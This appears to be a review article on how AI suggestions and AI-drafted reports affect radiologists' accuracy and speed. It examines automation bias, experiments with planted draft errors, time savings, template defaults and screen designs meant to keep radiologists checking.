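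The AI helped some radiologists and made others less accurate. The average change in a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, while their average error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more, and inaccurate predictions made radiologists' estimates worse.

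This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which experience helped. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If a senior radiologist resists bad advice but also gains less from good advice, the overall effect can be the same as for a junior colleague. They also split radiologists at a median of six years' experience, whereas the most resistant group in Dratsch and colleagues' study averaged more than 15 years.

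Measuring radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases can make weaker radiologists appear to gain the most, even if they don't. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more when both were measured on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

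### How AI can mislead readers and still help overall

The largest trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial reviewed by Sánchez, shows a clear benefit. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were also slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but this difference could be due to chance.

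Readers in the trial may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them. The trial measured the overall result, in which extra detections could outweigh such losses. A rough calculation shows how the trial's result can be consistent with those of Taib and colleagues. Their AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 14 fell by 32 percentage points. To offset that loss, sensitivity on the other 26 would have to rise by about 17 points. If an AI missed only one cancer in ten, with the same loss of sensitivity on those, a gain of about 4 points on the rest would be enough.

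Another eye-tracking study suggests that AI may both help and harm radiologists by changing where they look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps if the AI has marked the right place, but not if the cancer is somewhere else.

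AI can also help residents. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents assessed 112 mammography examinations alone, then again four weeks later with AI and their own first answers available. They changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents also considered 72.0% suspicious in the first session and 82.3% in the second. No group reassessed the images without AI, so some of this improvement may have come from taking a second look. The study also compared the residents' answers with expert opinion rather than confirmed diagnoses.

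### From a single suggestion to a whole draft

A BI-RADS category or a mark is a single claim, so the reader knows which claim to question. A draft chest CT report may contain 20 sentences, some with several claims. If each sentence independently had a 98% chance of being right, about a third of such drafts would contain at least one false sentence, and the radiologist would have no indication of which sentences were false.

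The word "Normal" on X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' study is similar to a false "Lungs: clear" in a drafted report, while an unmarked cancer in Taib and colleagues' study is more like a finding left out of the draft. Readers missed more cancers in both cases.

Drafts may be riskier in one respect, because readers in the experiments had to give their own answer, but a radiologist can leave a false sentence in a draft by doing nothing. But a full sentence can also contain more clues than a label. A radiologist who reads "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" knows where to look and what to measure, so an invented nodule should be fairly easy to reject.

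Evidence from written advice is still limited. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The task was closer to reading a draft than to looking for marks on a mammogram, but the doctors did not compare the text with images or edit it into a report.

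If the image experiments are a good guide, radiologists editing drafts will probably remove invented findings more reliably than they add missing ones, with the widest gap among experienced readers. Researchers can test this by counting the two kinds of error separately in edited drafts. They can also study errors that the image experiments did not include, such as a correct finding reported on the wrong side or a comparison with a scan that never took place.

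## What happens when radiologists edit a report drafted by AI?

Radiologists who start from an AI draft usually finish sooner, and on average their reports are about as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. Researchers know much less about how often errors in the draft survive editing, because they mostly score the finished report as a whole. In the experiment that comes closest to measuring this, researchers planted errors in drafts of chest CT reports, but only three people edited the drafts.

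### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues had a board-certified radiologist and two residents each report the same 20 chest CTs, ten by editing an AI draft and ten by editing a template that described every organ as normal. The two sets of scans were similar in the patients' age and sex and in the number of findings. The researchers lost one report to a recording error, leaving 30 that began as AI drafts and 29 that began as the template.

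The researchers made these drafts with GPT-4 rather than a model that reads images. GPT-4 wrote the findings from each scan's original report into the normal template, then added one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding, to half of the drafts. An independent radiologist later read all the signed reports and counted the errors he or she considered clinically significant.

The median time from opening a scan to signing the report was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 with the template. Reports contained an average of 0.27 significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, which works out to 8 errors compared with 11. A difference of three errors could easily be chance. If the errors were independent, the true error rate with drafts could be from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with the template.

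Those totals include every kind of significant error, and Acosta and colleagues don't say how many planted errors the readers left in. They report only that error rates did not differ significantly from the template's, whether or not the drafts contained planted errors. About 15 reports began with a flawed draft. Even if the readers had caught every planted error in all 15, the true share of flawed drafts that get through could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). In the earlier break-even example, a department where a fifth of the drafts are faulty could tolerate only 12% of those getting through. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, readers would have to correct 59 flawed drafts in a row.

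The comparison with a normal template probably favours the drafts, because the radiologist has to replace a template sentence for every abnormality, whereas the drafts already described most of them. When GPT-4 removed an abnormality from a draft, the template's normal sentence presumably replaced it, so even a flawed draft usually started with fewer false sentences than the template. The comparison is of little use for judging drafts against dictation into an empty window.

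The same false sentence may also be more dangerous in a draft, because the sentences around it are clearly about this patient. The software may have added to this problem by highlighting all text about abnormalities, whether it was right or wrong. This made an invented nodule stand out but left a normal sentence that missed a real nodule unmarked. The image experiments suggest that experienced readers already reject false marks more easily than they notice missing ones, so the highlighting may have drawn attention to the errors they were already more likely to catch.

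Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company one of them co-founded. The authors call the study a pilot and recommend a large trial that uses real AI drafts and examines different types and frequencies of error. No such trial seems to have appeared yet.

### How much time do drafts save?

From November 2023 to April 2024, a limited group of radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals, used AI drafts in their ordinary work. The drafts covered X-rays of all parts of the body and were ready within seconds. Radiologists could open one by selecting a template in their dictation software. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares 11,980 X-rays that they reported with drafts to 11,980 that they had reported before first using one. The mean time per X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists in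 the same sections who did not use the drafts got no faster over the period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals doesn't explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues, whose unedited drafts were discussed earlier, also had five radiologists read 758 public chest X-rays in one session without drafts and one with them, according to MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*. The drafts came from AIRead, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. AIRead did best in Lim and colleagues' comparison of unedited drafts.

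In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers in Aachen reported the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in typed prose, on a form with every field preset to "none" or "normal", and on the same form prefilled by AI. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of chest X-rays in a real hospital, found the largest saving as a proportion of the time taken without drafts.

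| Study | Examination | Without an AI draft | With an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT | 573 s | 435 s |
| *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* | X-rays of any body part | 189 s | 160 s |
| Hong and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 34 s | 20 s |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 88 s (prose), 37 s (preset form) | 25 s |
| *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* | Chest X-ray | 2 min | 32 s |

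The times in the table can't be used to rank the products, because some are means and others medians, and the researchers did not all time the same work. The time saved also depends on what the AI drafts are compared with. In Aachen, the preset form without AI saved 51 seconds compared with typed prose, and the AI's entries saved only another 12. If the researchers had compared the AI drafts with prose alone, they would have credited the AI with all 63 seconds. The readers had to type their prose, and dictation might have been faster, even though they could use keyboard shortcuts for stock phrases.

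Results also differ widely between radiologists, which averages don't show. In the chest CT experiment, one reader's median time fell from 678 to 356 seconds, while the other two readers' medians fell by 42 and 25 seconds. One of those two had a longer mean time with drafts (1,015 seconds compared with 947 without), which suggests that a few difficult cases took much longer. All three readers found that drafts reduced mental effort, but they rated their likelihood of recommending the system at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

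In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for X-rays categorised as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, and about a quarter of these reports took eight seconds or less. An expert may well need no longer than that to confirm that a clear X-ray is clear. But a draft that has missed a faint nodule also describes a normal chest, and 12 seconds leaves the radiologist little time to notice the error.

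### Do radiologists spend less time on the images?

A radiologist can save time by typing less or by looking less, and the difference matters for catching errors. Khoobi and colleagues used eye tracking to separate the two. They divided their readers, two medical students and six residents, into four novices and four more experienced readers. The readers reported on X-rays of intensive care patients using a form with eight fields, such as heart size and fluid on each side. Most findings had grades from "none" to "severe".

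This is how long, on average, their eyes rested on each X-ray:

| Readers | Typed prose | Form preset to normal | Form prefilled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| More experienced | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

The novices spent less than a third as long looking at the image when they had the AI's entries as when they wrote prose. The more experienced readers' viewing time hardly changed. They had looked at each X-ray for only about eight seconds to begin with, so most of the time they saved came from reporting.

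The researchers interpret the shorter viewing times as more efficient searching. They also emphasise that forms shifted attention from the report to the image. The X-ray's share of the time readers spent looking at either one did rise, from about 61% when they wrote prose to about 68% with the AI form. But the total fell so much that they still looked at the X-ray for far fewer seconds.

It is unclear whether the novices were searching efficiently or copying the AI's answers. They agreed with the experts more when they used the AI form, but the AI's entries were mostly right, so either behavior would have raised agreement. The order of the sessions adds to the uncertainty. Everyone wrote prose first, used the preset form at least two weeks later and the AI form at least two weeks after that, so by the end they were seeing each X-ray for the third time. The eye-tracking differences between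 the two forms were also not statistically significant. The fall in viewing time may therefore be due more to the form and to practice than to the AI.

Both forms drew readers' attention to the areas they covered and away from the tops of the lungs and structures outside the heart and lungs. The version of the form used in the experiment had no field for broken ribs or for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the researchers scored only the eight listed items, so a reader who overlooked a broken rib would have lost no points. An AI draft in full sentences might have a similar effect if it rarely mentioned the ribs, and a score that covered only what the draft mentioned would not reveal it.

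### Are the finished reports more accurate?

At Northwestern, radiologists rated 800 of the finished reports, half of which had begun as AI drafts. They didn't know who had written each report or whether the writer had been given a draft. Their four-point scale separated critical findings, where an error would change the patient's immediate treatment, from less important ones. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without an AI draft (p = 0.41), nor in the kinds of error the raters identified.

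This is reassuring about large effects, but a few draft errors could easily survive editing without noticeably changing such ratings. If 5% of the 400 drafts contained a critical error and the radiologists missed a third of these, about seven faulty reports would remain, or fewer than 2%. The raters agreed unanimously on only 61% of all reports, so seven would make little difference to the result.

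The researchers also counted addenda, the notes radiologists add to a signed report to correct it. There were 16 in the 11,980 reports written before the AI drafts were introduced and 17 in the 11,980 written with them. Radiologists write addenda only after someone notices a mistake, and the 0.14% rate with drafts is far below the error rates auditors find when they search reports. If a radiologist signs a draft that omits a small nodule, there may be no addendum for years.

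Selection could also have improved the results. Radiologists chose whether to bring up the draft, and those who found it useless for a certain type of X-ray may have stopped using it for that type. The study was not randomised, and the researchers had no independent second report on the same X-rays to compare with the edited drafts.

In one part of the study, a draft's omissions could go uncounted. The researchers tested whether the drafts could identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. They used radiologists' final reports as the standard, which identified 33 such patients among 97,651 X-rays. The software had flagged 24 of them, but its drafts for the other nine said there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists reported the pneumothorax in all nine, although many of them had no access to the drafts. But if a radiologist signed a draft that missed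 a pneumothorax, the patient was not among the 33, and the error did not count against the software or the radiologist.

In the same test, one patient went home from the emergency department because a preliminary reading had missed a large pneumothorax. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. The software had detected the pneumothorax, but nobody received its alerts during the test. A draft on the screen might have prevented the mistake.

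In the study by Hong and colleagues, AI drafts seem to have made radiologists somewhat more accurate. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives the example of a widened outline in the middle of the chest, which can signal a serious problem with the aorta. The radiologists detected 84.3% of these without drafts and 90.8% with them. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* reports that ratings of agreement and report quality also improved. According to the review, the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer. The five radiologists also saw the same images twice, like the mammography readers in earlier experiments, which may have helped them.

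*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* has a better design for this question, because two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports that began as AI drafts received an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. Their scores also varied less (standard deviation 0.50 versus 0.80), which may mean that the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports. A senior radiologist revised all reports before the hospital issued them, so these results don't show how many errors reached patients' records. They also come from junior radiologists, who probably have the most to gain from a good draft.

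### What companies have reported

Aidoc reported the largest improvement, with First Read, its investigational system for drafting reports from images. In November 2026, the company released results from more than 20,000 cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which had involved First Read, and judged whether any disagreement was likely to matter clinically.

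| Examination | Agreed with report, without First Read | Agreed with report, with First Read | Significant discrepancies, without | Significant discrepancies, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 94.5% | 97.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

If these rates hold, the benefit is substantial, at about 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports. Blinding the reviewers was a sensible precaution, but the results are preliminary and come from the system's developer. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it more for straightforward scans. The comparison would also partly reflect differences between radiologists if the faster or more careful ones adopted it first. Randomly assigning cases would remove both doubts.

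The 2.4% discrepancy rate also counts findings that the radiologist would have missed anyway together with false sentences that came from the draft, so it doesn't show how many errors the drafts introduced. Aidoc (2026) itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. In June 2026, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had given First Read a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays. This designation is meant to speed up access to promising devices and is not an approval.

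Another company release, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, reports that models found on average about 40% more of certain conditions. The researchers ran the models on 237,905 old examinations that radiologists had read without AI. No radiologist edited the drafts in this part of the research, so the 40% figure doesn't show how edited drafts perform. Expert panels then reviewed a sample of cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned a finding, which leaves out anything that both had missed. The company also reports that radiologists who used the models worked about 27% faster on CT and 31% faster on X-rays, but these figures don't show whether the radiologists picked up the extra findings or removed the false ones.

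In an independent review, Huang and colleagues assessed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to have a low risk of bias. Clinicians actively worked with the AI text while drafting in only 15 of the studies. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on safety as very low, so better studies could well find AI-written reports safer or less safe than the current evidence suggests.

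### What do radiologists change in a draft?

Radiologists at Northwestern rewrote much of the AI-drafted text. For a typical chest X-ray, they changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 in the draft, though a quarter of the chest drafts needed no more than 16 changes per 100 words. For other X-rays, the typical figure was 63. One might have expected fewer changes, because the model received the name of the radiologist who would read the X-ray, presumably so that it could imitate their style.

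As in the Basel proofreading study, these numbers measure rewriting, not errors. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* shows that radiologists did not sign every AI draft unchanged, but it doesn't report what share of wrong statements they corrected.

Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers spent an average of 18.3 seconds editing a model's impression and changed 12.3 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the radiologists' baseline. The baseline seems to have been impressions radiologists had already written. If so, the 12.2 seconds exclude the time spent writing them, and a drafted impression could still save time overall.

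What may happen as radiologists get used to drafts is more worrying. In another study led by Hong, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, a research model by Kakao Brain. Their interpretation time fell by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose considerably during the study. The researchers attribute this to growing confidence in the drafts.

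Unless the model improved during the study or the later X-rays were easier, the radiologists changed how they handled its drafts. They may have learned that an unfamiliar phrase was acceptable and stopped rewriting it, which would be harmless. They may also have stopped checking sentences that had always been right. Researchers could test this by comparing the drafts that radiologists approved unchanged early and late in the study. If the late ones contain more errors, the radiologists had become less careful. Hong and colleagues recommend further research on how growing confidence affects decisions.

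Radiologists can also make a draft worse. Khoobi and colleagues measured how well each report matched the majority view of six experts, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Readers scored 0.58 with prose, 0.60 with the preset form and 0.71 with the form the AI had filled in. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on balance the readers' changes to its entries reduced agreement with the experts.

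House style may explain part of that gap. The model was trained on the same hospital's reports, so its drafts may reflect where local radiologists draw the line between "mild" and "moderate", which a student could not be expected to know. The readers had also been told that the AI was unfinished and could make mistakes, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it, so they may have overruled it too often.

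The readers' low trust in the AI draft doesn't show that they caught its errors. The same reader can change a correct "moderate" to "mild" and leave a false "none" in place. The overall score combines both kinds of mistake, and the study did not count the wrong entries that readers kept.

### Why average accuracy can hide the draft's errors

A reader in Aachen who accepted every entry on the AI form would have scored 0.81, well above the average for any group of readers, while leaving in all of the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy therefore doesn't measure how carefully people check drafts. When the AI is more accurate than its users, people who don't check can even score higher than those who do.

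The same thing can happen in a hospital. As in the break-even model, drafts can reduce the total number of errors even if many of their own get through. In this invented example, two departments each report 1,000 CTs and achieve exactly the improvement that Aidoc reported, from 44 significant errors to 24:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without drafts | 44 | 44 |
| Drafts with a significant error | 30 | 30 |
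| Of these, missed by the radiologist | 2 | 18 |
| Radiologists' errors on sound drafts | 22 | 6 |
| Total errors with drafts | 24 | 24 |

Radiologists miss 7% of the faulty drafts in department A and 60% in department B, but a study that counts only errors in finished reports would find the two departments equally safe. Department B's radiologists do little to correct the drafts, but the drafts prevent nearly all of the mistakes the radiologists would make on their own.

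The difference matters when the software changes. Suppose an update doubles the number of faulty drafts to 60, perhaps because the new version handles images from one scanner badly. If radiologists miss the same share as before and make the same number of other errors, the total rises from 24 to 26 in department A and from 24 to 42 in department B, which removes nearly all of the benefit. Before the update, department B could not have told from the average that its results depended on the model continuing to perform well.

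The 24 patients with faulty reports may also not all be among the 44 who would have had one without drafts. In department B, up to 18 of the 24 might have had a correct report if the radiologist had worked without a draft. More patients benefit than are harmed, so a hospital could reasonably decide to use the drafts. But the lower error rate would not help a patient whose radiologist missed an obvious tumour because the draft left it out.

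To tell the two departments apart, researchers would have to keep each original draft, have experts compare it with the images, and then check whether the signed report still contains its errors. They would also need a second radiologist to report some of the same scans without a draft, as in the study of junior radiologists, because an unaided radiologist would have made some of the surviving errors too. Acosta and colleagues already had most of what this requires, because they knew exactly which errors GPT-4 had added to their 15 flawed drafts. A future study could publish the number of added errors that remained in the signed reports with very little extra work.

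## Can the template, the screen or the order of reading keep radiologists checking?

Changes to templates, screens and the order of reading can prevent some errors, but there is little evidence yet that any of them helps radiologists find false sentences in an AI draft. Researchers have tested some template changes in everyday reporting, but most of the evidence on screens and reading order comes from mammograms, written cases and an experiment with pictures of meals.

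### Empty fields and shorter templates

The simplest way to prevent a leftover "Adrenal glands normal" is to leave the adrenal field empty in the template and make the radiologist fill it in before signing.

Olthof, Leusveld and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Structured Reporting in Radiology*, tested a short template at a Dutch hospital group. After telling a doctor about an urgent finding, the radiologist gave a voice command. The software inserted a short text with the date and time, then moved the cursor to an empty field for the doctor's name. Radiologists filled in this field in 655 of the 657 reports that used the template in the first year, and in all 443 in a later period. In reports without the template, they identified the doctor in 74.5% and 89.9% of cases in the same two periods. Use of the template was voluntary and rose from 30% to 83% of the reports that mentioned such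 a conversation.

An empty field therefore seems to work well as a reminder. But these radiologists had just spoken to the person whose name they entered, while a radiologist who reaches an empty adrenal field at the end of a long scan can say "normal" without going back to the images. The Dutch template also contained a default, a fixed phrase for how the conversation took place. That item was complete in nearly every report that used the template, whether or not the phrase was true.

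NORCAL Group's *Issues with Identical and Default Text When Using EHR Efficiency Tools* (2017), advice from a malpractice insurer on medical records in general, recommends software that doesn't generate normal findings automatically and makes the doctor tick each item instead. Doctors can still tick items without checking the text this produces, as one of the insurer's own cases shows. A physician ticked "normal" beside "skin exam" for most of his patients, and the template supplied two sentences about the colour and texture of their skin. His lawyers found the same sentences in the files of other patients who didn't need a skin examination. He had never compared the printouts and couldn't explain the similarity.

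Empty fields also take time to fill. If a chest CT template has ten negative statements and each takes two seconds to dictate, every normal scan takes the radiologist 20 seconds longer. Removing the defaults may not remove the ready-made text, because radiologists can save their own normal paragraph under a voice command, where the department is less likely to notice a mistake.

There is a good case for some defaults, because they make normal reports quick and complete and provide the explicit negatives that referring doctors want. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* cites a study in which 85% of clinicians preferred structured reports. According to Radiology Business' *Providers share their own experience building structured radiology report templates*, Herts and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic advise against the bare word "normal" because they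 think it looks lazy and leaves open what counts as normal. "No adrenal nodules" is more informative, and probably easier to check, because it names the thing to look for.

They compromise by using a default only where it is an "overwhelmingly probable" description of the organ, and by offering a pick list where radiologists prefer different wording. This should reduce the number of false defaults, but those that remain will be the sentences radiologists have most reason to trust. If a template contained ten independent defaults, each true for 99% of patients, nearly 10% of reports would start with at least one false sentence. With four defaults, about 4% would.

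By that calculation, short templates are better. The Cincinnati department kept only statements needed for diagnosis, and its rate of retained template statements fell, though other changes may have contributed. The radiologist Charles Kahn, quoted by Health Imaging, also wants few fields, arranged in the order radiologists look at the image. A task force, also cited in Health Imaging, warns that irrelevant template text can make a report harder for referring doctors to follow. But cutting a line also removes the radiologist's reminder to look at the organ it covers.

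Replacing default sentences with menus can create new problems. Medical Xpress's *Structured reporting software creates less complete and accurate radiology reports* (2009) describes a study at Wake Forest University in which reports built from pull-down menus were less complete and accurate than free-text reports. Software has changed since then, but a department still has good reason to test a new template on real scans before making it compulsory.

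### Owners, versions and recalls

Even a carefully written template becomes wrong if the examination changes and nobody updates the text, as with the shortened lung scan that no longer reaches the adrenal glands. If each template has a named owner, radiologists know whom to tell about the error. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend that radiologists approve a template before they use it, and that departments set aside resources to maintain their template libraries.

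Version control would let the owner correct past reports as well as future ones. The software would keep every dated version of a template and record which version each report started from. Suppose the department shortened its lung scan on 1 March and someone noticed the faulty adrenal line on 20 April. Staff could find every report that started from the faulty version between those dates, set aside those in which the radiologist had changed the line, and correct the rest. Without this record, they could search for the sentence but couldn't easily tell which reports had got it from the template.

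The software could also count how often radiologists delete each default. If many of them repeatedly delete the same line, the owner should hear about it, even if each radiologist assumed the problem concerned only one patient.

These measures take the template's owner some hours, but they add no time to reading each scan and don't depend on a tired reader noticing anything. They can't correct a default that is usually true but false for one patient. They are still proposals, and it is unclear how many errors a template recall would find in practice.

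*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends rechecking automated measurements when the software version changes, because an update can alter how they perform. It makes sense for departments to take the same precaution with a model that drafts reports.

### Marking where each sentence came from

In an on-screen report, dictated sentences, unedited template defaults and AI text usually look alike. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes software that shows the source of drafted text, such as a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or a finding the radiologist has confirmed. The software would flag unsupported claims and draft the impression from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that are linked to evidence.

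In the invented chest CT, a forgotten adrenal line led to the sentence "No sign of spread to the upper abdomen." If the software had marked that line as an unconfirmed default, which requires no clicks, the radiologist could have seen that the reassuring conclusion rested on template text and stopped the error from spreading.

Marking the source of each sentence is less useful for a complete AI draft, where every sentence has the same source. Knowing the source may also have little effect. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists thought less of advice labelled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy.

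Results from breast screening are mixed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Yet the second reader raised sensitivity much less after an AI reading than after a human one. Both results could be true if readers readily rejected the AI's false alarms but trusted it when it found nothing. If so, a label that prompts radiologists to delete invented findings may do little to help them notice missing ones.

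### Highlights, links and confidence ratings

Software that highlights only abnormal findings, as in the chest CT experiment with planted errors, draws the radiologist's attention to false alarms but not to a false "Lungs clear". The false alarms also take time to check. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, according to AuntMinnie. A better display might highlight every sentence the radiologist has not yet checked, including the normal ones.

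Another proposal is to link each sentence in the report to the part of the image it describes. When the radiologist clicks on "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", the viewer opens at that spot. This should save time and expose invented nodules quickly. It works less well for "no nodules", which describes both entire lungs, and an omitted finding has no sentence to click on.

A link can also make a wrong claim more convincing. Doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

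An experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, had the opposite result. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. When the wrong category appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one.

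The heatmap may have helped, but the session with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each mammogram for the third time. The study's adjusted estimate is a 44% fall in the odds of following a wrong category, smaller than the fall of about 60% implied by the raw percentages. Because the researchers altered the category by hand, the heatmap presumably still reflected the model's original answer, and the mismatch could have revealed the error. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the category come from the same faulty analysis.

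Software can also show how confident the model is. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a system for mammograms that indicates how reliable its reading is. Its sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The second figure would be poor in ordinary screening, where more than 99% of women have no cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures whether radiologists who see the reliability rating make fewer mistakes.

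A confidence rating can also reflect how common a phrase is rather than whether it is true. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a prototype that shows suggested next words in light grey until the radiologist accepts them with the Tab key. It makes a suggestion only if the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words, is above 0.5. "No pneumothorax" appears in so many chest X-ray reports that the model could give it a high probability even when it is false.

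*UR²-MLLM* (2026) proposes a model that marks uncertain areas of a chest X-ray and inspects them again before it writes the impression. The model learns what counts as uncertain from hedged sentences in existing reports, such as one describing a heart outline that "appears enlarged". This may help with findings that radiologists tend to hedge. But a confident false negative contains no hedge, so the model might not reinspect the areas where a second check is most needed.

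The strongest evidence for on-screen warnings comes from written cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six cases and could see ChatGPT's recommendations, but in three cases the researchers had added serious errors to the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models supplied the ratings.

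The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have made the difference. I expect most of the improvement came from the light, because only the light showed which recommendation to doubt.

The light also depends on the rating models detecting ChatGPT's error. If they make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

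### Reading the images before opening the draft

A radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the draft can't anchor on the draft while forming that opinion. If the two then disagree, the radiologist has a reason to look again. This should help with omissions in particular, since the radiologist has already searched the images without the draft.

Such interventions, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, interrupt quick, habitual judgement and make people think a case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer before seeing the suggestion,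 click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Cognitive forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that participants with cognitive forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%), though that difference could be due to chance. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Some participants who saw the suggestion at once also saw a confidence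 percentage when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

Two studies of medical images had conflicting results on whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

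In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment, giving an answer before seeing the AI's offered radiologists almost no protection against its errors. They changed a correct first answer to match the AI's wrong category in 33.9% of the altered cases, and followed the wrong category in 36.1% when they saw it first. Even that small gap may overstate the benefit of reading independently, because the 36.1% presumably includes mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. However, a shift of one category is easy to rationalise, and radiologists might hold more firmly to something they had plainly seen, such as a collapsed lung.

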